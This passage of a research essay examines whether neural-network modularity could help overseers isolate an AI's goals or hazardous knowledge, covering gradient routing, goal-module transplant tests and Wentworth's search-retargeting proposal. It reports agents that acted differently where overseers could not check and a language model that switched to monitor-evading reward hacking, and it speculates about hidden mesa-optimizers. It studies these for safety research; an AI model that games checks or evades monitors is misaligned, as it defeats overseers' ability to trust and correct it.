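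This is good evidence that the parts perform operations useful outside their original place. But the researchers connected the parts, so it does not show that the network itself used its adder to calculate a(a + b). Recombining the parts also worked in networks trained without a penalty, though those parts were much larger.

Average test accuracy can also hide changes in how a network handles borderline cases after it is divided into components. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* that the divided network should match the original near its decision boundaries, where a small change in the input changes the answer. In their tests, language transformers largely met this standard, but vision models often did not.

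### The same operation, learned twice

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) had earlier tested whether networks reuse their parts without help. They froze a trained network and, for each operation, trained a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. A penalty on keeping weights left only those the operation needed.

Networks used partly different weights for different operations. When an extra input specified whether a network should add or multiply two numbers, the two operations shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than in the first and last layers.

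The networks did much worse at reusing weights for the same operation. Csordás and colleagues trained them to take four numbers, a, b, c and d, and return a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. The non-recurrent networks received one pair at a time, so they could have used the same weights to add both pairs. But the networks learned addition separately for each pair. When the researchers deleted the weights needed for a + b, accuracy on a + b fell from 100 to 20 per cent, while accuracy on c + d was still 94 per cent. In an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, the figures were 2 and 100 per cent.

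These networks have separate parts with separate effects, so they would pass a double-dissociation test. But their modules are divided by where numbers enter and leave the network, and both do the same kind of calculation. Finding one part that adds therefore doesn't show that no other part of the network adds.

A mask might pick out weights that could do the job instead of the weights that normally do it. Béna and Goodman noted that masks can find working subnetworks even in random networks. The deletion test largely rules this out here, because the network could barely compute a + b without the weights the mask had selected.

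Csordás and colleagues suggested that networks fail to reuse parts because routing is hard to learn. To use one adder for both pairs, a network has to bring c and d to it in the same form as a and b, then send the result somewhere else. In an ordinary network, the same weights both move and transform information, so moving it unchanged requires a special arrangement of weights.

They also trained a network on a series of tasks that differed only in how they scrambled the pixels of handwritten digits. The network could have learned each new task by changing only its first layer to undo the scrambling. But each new task shared few weights with earlier ones until the network began to run out of free weights.

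Spare capacity seems to encourage duplication in both sets of experiments. In Béna and Goodman's networks, both halves could learn both digits when they had enough neurons, and Csordás and colleagues' networks learned the same operation again when they had unused weights. This is a reason to expect that limiting resources would reduce duplication, though limiting connections could also make routing harder.

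Later work suggests that specialised parts are not enough for reuse. Béna and Goodman cite studies in which networks with specialised parts did not always combine them to handle new cases. The a(a + b) result fits the routing explanation, because the network's parts worked in a new combination once people connected them.

### Separate functions in the same neurons

All of these tests look for a division between groups of neurons or weights, so they can miss functions that are separate but spread over the same neurons. Suppose that m is a network's evidence about motion and c its evidence about colour, and that two neurons have activities

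m + c and m − c.

Silencing either neuron damages the evidence about both motion and colour. But the average of the two activities is m, and subtracting it from each leaves c and −c. This removes the motion evidence and keeps the colour evidence intact.

Saha and colleagues looked for this kind of separation in ten recurrent networks, each with 256 neurons. Each network received noisy evidence about motion and colour together, with a signal indicating which to report. The team trained a linear map to collect the information needed for each decision into its own set of directions in the neurons' joint activity. They then removed one set from the activity at every time step while the network ran.

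With 15 directions in each set, removing the motion directions reduced accuracy on motion by about 39 per cent and accuracy on colour by less than 4 per cent. Removing the colour directions reduced accuracy on colour much more than accuracy on motion. The double-dissociation score is the smaller of the two intended losses in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended losses, or zero if the result is negative. It averaged 0.28 when directions were removed and nearly zero when sets of neurons were removed instead.

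A score of 0.28 is higher than it may seem. The intact networks chose correctly between two answers about 87 per cent of the time, and guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. A perfect separation that reduced each decision to guessing would therefore score only about 0.37.

The two-neuron example needs only a rotation, but rotations found almost no separation in these networks. The successful maps also had to stretch some directions more than others. A flexible enough map might create a separation that the network does not have, so Saha and colleagues compared the trained maps with random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts. The trained maps scored 0.26 in this comparison, and the random maps scored 0.0009. Maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01.

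The method also did not separate tasks that share most of their computation, as expected of a valid method. In the networks trained on 11 tasks, one task was to report the stronger of two stimuli, and another was the same comparison with a delay between the stimuli. The best score for separating these two was about 0.05 in softplus networks and zero in tanh networks, compared with 0.70 and 0.47 for two unrelated tasks.

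A network's activity can contain information about a function in a direction that the network hardly uses. Saha and colleagues found a single direction that accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in the motion evidence, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A test that only reads information from the activity could therefore identify the wrong part of the network as performing the function.

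Saha and colleagues also applied the method to larger vision and language models. In one vision model, an image's nearest neighbours in the "style" directions shared its artistic style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the "content" directions. Dividing the model by neurons instead of directions gave a ratio of only 1.1. Grammar and meaning separated in a similar way in language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. But they did not remove the directions from these larger models and test how the models behaved, so the evidence that the functions work independently comes from the small recurrent networks.

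The method also requires people to name two functions in advance and supply examples that distinguish them, so it can test a suspected division of labour but can't find functions that nobody has thought of.

### When the measures disagree

Different measures of wiring can give conflicting results, as much as measures of function can. Csordás and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which Daniel Filan and others found groups of strongly connected neurons in ordinary trained networks. Filan later said that repeating the experiments with a different measure showed no more modularity than expected by chance. The AI Safety Camp team found that a measure based on the size of the weights and another based on how strongly nodes affect one another could give opposite results on whether a network was modular at all.

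Even a module that does one job can be hard to understand. Saha and colleagues distinguish modularity from superposition, in which many features share a limited number of directions. A part of a network could handle every decision about motion and nothing else, yet represent many overlapping features of motion. Damaging that part would show what it is for, but not how it works.

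## Would the modules fall where an overseer needs them?

The modules probably wouldn't fall where an overseer needs them by default. A connection cost divides a network where removing connections hurts performance least, and changing goals separate what changes from what stays the same. An overseer would get a useful boundary only if the designers could vary what the overseer needs separated. No experiment seems to have produced a separate module for an agent's goal this way. Researchers have had more success choosing the boundary before training and controlling which weights each example can change, but they then have to name what they want to separate and label at least some examples of it.

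### Three useful boundaries

Someone overseeing an AI system would like its goal to be separate from its knowledge of the world, so that they could read or replace the goal without making the system less competent. If the system plans by search, comparing possible courses of action and picking the best, they would also want the search procedure to be separate from the target it searches for. They would want hazardous knowledge to be separate from the rest, so that a developer could delete what a model knows about making pathogens and keep what it knows about treating infections.

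There is no obvious reason why a network's modules would follow any of these boundaries. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that hazardous and benign scientific tasks share vocabulary, ways of writing and lines of reasoning. Attempts to remove the hazardous part from a trained model therefore tend to damage the benign part too.

### Why changing the goal might isolate it

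In Kashtan and Alon's logic circuits, the gates that had to change between AND and OR ended up in separate modules from the gates that stayed useful. If that holds generally, designers could choose where a network divides by choosing what to vary in training. To put the network's goal in its own module, they would vary only the goal.

This was the thinking behind the AI Safety Camp team's idea of a "goal module", which they imagined testing on an agent in a small two-dimensional world. They also considered the reverse, in which the goal stays fixed and the skills needed to reach it vary. By the same logic, either version should put a boundary between goal and skills. The team called this idea vague and thought it might also need a connection cost.

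The argument is more attractive if networks tend to divide the world as people do. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is roughly that they do. According to *Natural Abstraction*, a reference page on the hypothesis, most of the detail in a system doesn't matter far away from it, and a short summary contains nearly everything that does. For example, a gas has an enormous number of molecules, but knowing its temperature and pressure is enough for most purposes. The hypothesis also holds that people's ordinary concepts are summaries of this kind, and that many different kinds of mind would learn roughly the same ones. The AI Safety Camp team saw these summaries as the interfaces between parts of the world that can change separately.

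The theory behind this is incomplete. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) set out the main claims, proved versions of several of Wentworth's theorems, and criticised the project's progress, relevance to alignment and methods. Wentworth agreed that several key claims lacked theoretical support. The hypothesis is also hard to test on current AI systems, because they learn from text and pictures that people made and could end up with human concepts for that reason alone.

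The natural abstraction hypothesis might hold for trees and doors but not for goals. Wentworth has said he is more confident that the things people value are natural abstractions than that human values themselves are.

### Retargeting a search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth described what an overseer might do if module boundaries fell in the right places. The proposal assumes that a model has an internal concept for something worth aiming at, such as what its user intends, and that it plans with a general search procedure that can take different targets. The overseer would find both and make the concept the search's target. If this worked, it would replace whatever objective the model had learned with one people chose.

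Wentworth acknowledged that people would still have to choose the right target, and that they would probably have to keep resetting it during training, while the search was only partly formed, so that a model didn't become dangerous before they intervened. He also didn't think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted in the comments that capable models would contain such a search. A model that can do 10^15 calculations can't compare 10^100 plans, so the main difficulty is choosing which few to consider. The rules of thumb it uses to choose them may suit only one goal. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with a lot of specialised knowledge about how to win. Much of that knowledge would be useless if the goal were instead to keep as many pawns as possible.

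Wentworth replied that a general procedure can produce its own rules of thumb. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a rough guide to any destination. He also argued that people are retargetable, citing a colleague whose job had included moderating online debates and finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice. By the end of the exchange, Shah accepted that a model could have a search procedure that calls itself on smaller problems, and that people might redirect only the outermost call. But he still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to what they were trained on.

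Changing the goal during training is directly relevant to this disagreement, because rules of thumb that suit only one goal are worth learning only if the goal stays the same.

### An agent whose reward keeps changing

An agent in an open 10 × 10 grid earns a reward for reaching one square. If the reward never moves, the agent needs to know only each square's distance from the reward, because it can then step to whichever neighbouring square is closer. These 100 distances combine the goal with the map, so nearly all of them change if the reward moves.

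The agent could instead store the distance between every pair of squares, which takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 numbers, and keep a separate record of where the reward is. Or it could keep that record but store only which squares are next to each other, which takes 180 links, and search for a route each time. Both alternatives need more storage than the combined table of 100 numbers, and the second also needs more computation. This is wasteful if the reward never moves. If it moves often, however, the agent with the combined table has to relearn the table every time, while an agent using either alternative only has to update its record of the reward's location. Neural networks don't store tables like these, but they face a similar trade-off.

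The training regime would therefore keep the grid the same and periodically choose a new rewarded square. The squares would come from a large set, so the network couldn't become tuned to one switch. Each period would have to be long enough for the agent to find the new reward, but too short for the rest of the network to specialise in it. The reward's location could not be one of the agent's inputs. The prediction is that a small group of weights would come to store the current target, while the weights for the map and for route planning would stay nearly the same when the reward moved.

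A transplant would test this. The researchers would save the network when the reward is at A and again after it has moved to B, then copy the weights of the suspected goal module from the second version into the first. Both versions should come from the same training run, because two networks trained separately may represent squares in different ways. These are the main possible results:

| What the agent does after the transplant | What it suggests |
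|---|---|
| Goes to B by a short route | The module holds the goal, and the rest is general |
| Still goes to A | The goal is somewhere else |
| Goes to B by a poor route | Some navigation skill is in the module, or the rest is tuned to A |
| Wanders or gets stuck | The two parts depend on each other in other ways |

The module must also be small, since copying the whole network would trivially change the goal. Copying an equal number of weights from elsewhere in the network should not change the goal in the same way. A harder test would be to write a target into the module by hand, using a square that was never rewarded in training. An overseer would need to do this to give the agent a new goal without retraining it.

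An earlier result gives the idea some support. When rewards were placed at random, Dorrell and colleagues' networks represented an agent's position and its displacement from the reward in separate neurons. But those networks only had to output both quantities, not act on a goal, so there was no goal to transplant.

### When the model can read its goal

Most useful AI systems receive their goals as input. A language model gets its instructions in the prompt and uses the same weights for every instruction. If the weights don't have to change when the goal does, a goal module no longer makes adaptation faster. Even without instructions, an agent with memory could keep its weights fixed by working out the current goal from its recent rewards.

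In that case, the goal can end up in each module that needs it rather than in a separate one, as happened in Soligo and colleagues' key environment. The input that identified the correct key fed both navigation modules, however strong the connection cost was.

The best reply is that a network may still divide into modules because it has to meet many demands with one set of weights, as Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's gene networks did. Designers could also withhold the goal during training, as in the grid example. But then people would have to retrain the agent or successfully edit its weights whenever they wanted it to do something new.

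For a model that takes instructions, a module for the current instruction would also be of limited use to an overseer, who can already read the prompt. The overseer needs to know whether the model will keep following instructions when it could do otherwise. That disposition is supposed to stay the same throughout training, so varying the instructions does not help isolate it in a module.

### Cheap cuts

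A connection cost removes the connections a network can most easily do without, which may not be the ones that cross a boundary people care about. The networks of Soligo and colleagues' agents split into modules by axis of movement. This division is sensible, but it doesn't help an overseer who wants to read the agent's goal.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, found that one block of their clustered image network mainly recognised ships but also helped with aeroplanes and birds. They suggested that all three have a pointed front. If so, the block responds to a real similarity, but it would not help someone who wanted to keep animals apart from vehicles.

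One reply comes from the natural abstraction hypothesis. If the world's parts interact through short summaries, and people's concepts follow the same divisions, then the connections a network can most easily do without should often be those between concepts. The movement axes mildly support this view, since people also think in terms of left and right, up and down. The view is less encouraging for goals, because a goal affects nearly every decision an agent makes, so its connections to the rest of the network should be among the last that a connection cost removes.

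A goal module is still possible. If the network formed a single copy of the goal and routed it wherever it was needed, the goal could reach the rest of the network through one narrow link. But ordinary networks may form a second copy instead, as Csordás and colleagues' networks did with addition.

### Where a mesa-optimizer could sit

Even if training produced one module for the current target and another for navigation, the navigation module could contain a complete mesa-optimizer that used the target only because doing so had earned reward. The mesa-optimizer's objective could also be spread over both modules. Both cases are consistent with the evidence for modules, because modules can divide the work and still share an objective.

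Redrawing the reward strengthens one version of this worry. The rewarded square changes between periods, but going to it always earns reward. An agent could therefore learn to value reward itself and use the "goal module" only to record where the reward currently is. That agent would pass the transplant test, because with the new module it would believe the reward was at B and go there. But the objective the overseer most needed to know about would still be in the part that never changed.

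Researchers could respond with a more demanding transplant test, similar to testing Hubinger and colleagues' maze agent with a blue door. They could put the target for B into the grid agent and then show it that the reward was at C. An agent whose goal was to reach B should still go there, while one whose goal was reward should go to C if it could update its beliefs. This check is useful, but only for alternatives the researchers have thought of, and its results would be harder to trust if the agent were capable enough to recognise the test.

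### What passes through a narrow link

A link between two modules can carry more information than its label describes. If the agent has eight possible goals, the goal module needs to send only three bits to identify the current one. A single connection that carries a 16-bit number therefore has room for 13 more bits. The links between the two halves of Béna and Goodman's network had the same kind of spare capacity.

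Researchers could round the signal to one of eight agreed values and hold it constant for the whole task. If the agent did worse, the link had been carrying something that the label left out. Otherwise, the agent had not needed anything else from the link. Adding noise to the link during training would have a similar effect, because it would make fine differences in the signal unreliable.

A module may also be able to do more than its label suggests. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into a short code and then rebuilds them. When the network was trained only on the digits 0 to 4, or only on 5 to 9, its code could also be used to rebuild the other digits with little error. A module trained on one task may therefore be able to do related tasks it wasn't trained on, and rounding its output to agreed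 values would not reveal this.

### Distinctions nobody has thought of

Designers must know that two things are different before they can separate them by varying one. In the maze with red doors, nobody thought to vary the colour. Varying it would have solved much of the problem without a module, because an agent that sought red things would have done badly in training. The method therefore helps least with unforeseen goals, which overseers have most reason to fear.

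Designers could vary many features of the world at random, which might separate some things they hadn't thought to distinguish. This would probably help with features like colour. But designers have to represent a feature in the environment somehow before they can randomise it, and the difference between "helpful" and "helpful while someone is checking" is much harder to vary than the colour of a door.

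A more hopeful possibility is that examples of part of a category could capture the rest of it. The evidence for this comes from experiments whose designers chose the boundary themselves.

### Choosing the boundary in advance

Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing, which lets designers decide which parts of a network learn from which examples. In its simplest form, an ordinary gradient step gains one extra factor. If θ_j is a group of weights and L_i is the network's error on example i, the change in the weights is

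Δθ_j = −η Σ_i m_ij ∂L_i/∂θ_j,

where η is the size of the step. The mask m_ij is 1 if example i may change group j and 0 if it may not. In their own experiments, Cloud and colleagues instead applied masks to the signals that pass backward through chosen layers, which has a similar purpose. In both versions, the masks affect only how the network learns from an example, and the whole network can still take part in processing it. After training, the designers can delete a group of weights along with whatever it has learned.

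They assigned the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other, and added a penalty on the code's activity to encourage the halves to specialise. They then trained a new decoder on the second half alone. It could rebuild 5 to 9, but produced almost the same blur for each digit from 0 to 4. So the routing removed the overlap that had appeared when the network simply trained on half of the digits.

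Labels for a narrow category also captured related material. Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one number in the internal activity of a language model with 303 million parameters. The other words most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", an effect the researchers called absorption. Once a region of the network has learned something useful from the labelled examples, it also helps with similar unlabelled ones. That leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct, so the rest is less likely to learn the same thing.

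The closest existing result to the transplant test comes from their agent in a 5 × 5 grid, which could reach either a diamond or a ghost. The researchers wanted it to go to diamonds, but they could check which it had reached in only some episodes, and the agent could tell which squares they could check. Ordinary training with a penalty for ghosts taught it to avoid ghosts where the researchers could check and to go to nearby ones where they couldn't. With gradient routing, the agent had one network for diamonds and another for ghosts, and each episode the researchers could check updated only the matching network. When they used only the diamond network, the agent went to diamonds even where nobody could check. With 5 per cent of squares open to checking, gradient routing did about as well as the other methods did with six times as many.

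This changed the agent's aim while leaving it able to navigate. But the designers had supplied the two networks and a gate to choose between them, and each network could have learned navigation separately. The experiment therefore shows that people can assign aims to different parts of an agent, but not that they can remove a goal and leave one general planner intact.

### Hazardous knowledge in chosen weights

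In a crude first test on hazardous knowledge, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to a small region of a 700-million-parameter language model. Deleting that region raised the model's error on ordinary text slightly more than its error on text about hazardous biology. The damage was clearly greater for biology only after a little further training, which restored most of the model's general ability. The increase in error was then 0.18 on hazardous biology and 0.03 on ordinary text.

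Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a cleaner version. They reserved a small part of each layer for knowledge of the subject to be removed. Text labelled as belonging to that subject could change only the reserved weights. Some of the other text was processed with the reserved weights switched off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining text, which could include unlabelled examples of the subject, trained the whole network as usual.

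They applied this to biology in a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was worse at biology, for a given level of general ability, than models trained without the biology articles. They then measured how much text, half of it biology, the models needed to relearn what they had lost:

| How biology was removed | Biology text needed to recover it |
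|---|---|
| A standard unlearning method, after training | 13 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
| Reserved weights, deleted after training | 92 million tokens |

So the knowledge was about as hard to recover as if the model had never read the articles. The method made training on general knowledge about 5 or 6 per cent less efficient, a small loss compared with the 100-fold or greater loss in Gao and colleagues' sparse models.

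The clearest advantage over leaving text out is that this method works even when the labels are incomplete. Shilov and colleagues showed this by removing Spanish from a small bilingual model. A fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, so the model trained on 144 million tokens of Spanish as ordinary text. After the deletion, its Spanish was about as good as that of a normal model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount. This leakage was smaller in larger models, though the largest in this comparison had only 64 million parameters.

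Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to models of up to 5 billion parameters, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Developers can switch each module on or off, so one training run gives 16 combinations. A hospital's version of a model could then include virology while the public version left it out. To measure how much knowledge of a removed subject remained, Roland and colleagues estimated how much of its training an ordinary model would need to predict text on that subject equally well. When only half of the text had labels, an ordinary model would need 60 per cent of its training to match their method, and 85 per cent to match a model trained without the labelled text.

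Prediction error is an indirect measure of what a model knows, because general knowledge of language helps to predict any text. A score of 60 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the model kept 60 per cent of its virology. Shilov and colleagues also relied on prediction error, and their models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities. Roland and colleagues did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Someone could still put the missing information into the prompt.

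No training method can fully separate a dangerous task from an ordinary one if both need some of the same knowledge. Any boundary will either leave some of the danger or remove some of the usefulness. Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may be impossible in such cases.

### From knowledge to motives

Researchers have recently applied routing to behavior closer to goals. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it against reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend. They added two sets of new weights to a language model. When a monitor caught the model cheating, that example could change only one of the sets, and they deleted that set after training.

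In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model had to solve arithmetic puzzles and return a program that checked its answer. It could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passed, which the monitor detected, or by removing a rule from the check, which the monitor missed. Penalising the detected cheating taught the model to cheat by removing a rule instead in about 26 per cent of cases. With routing, all cheating fell to nearly zero after the deletion, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than it had before training.

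This is only part of an answer to the problem of distinctions that nobody has thought of. The undetected kinds of cheating never became common during training, apparently because the model was already earning its reward in an easier way, so the removable weights may have had little to absorb. In some of six simpler environments, the model did use undetected forms throughout training, and deleting the weights suppressed those too. But these forms closely resembled the detected ones. In one environment, the model earned extra reward for using words such as "actually" and "indeed", and the monitor missed only "indeed".

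Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail if what the removable weights learn from detected cheating doesn't carry over to undetected cheating. Removing those weights can also remove useful skills that happen to form in them, and the method often did worse on the intended task than a simple penalty. In two of the simpler environments, performance on that task fell to near zero unless they also trained the model with the removable weights switched off.

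Designers could combine routing with the grid agent whose reward keeps moving. After each move, they would let only a chosen group of weights change until the agent found the new target. The differences between goals would then have to be stored in those weights, so designers would not have to rely on a module forming there on its own. But anything all the training goals shared, including a desire for reward itself, could still end up in the rest of the network.
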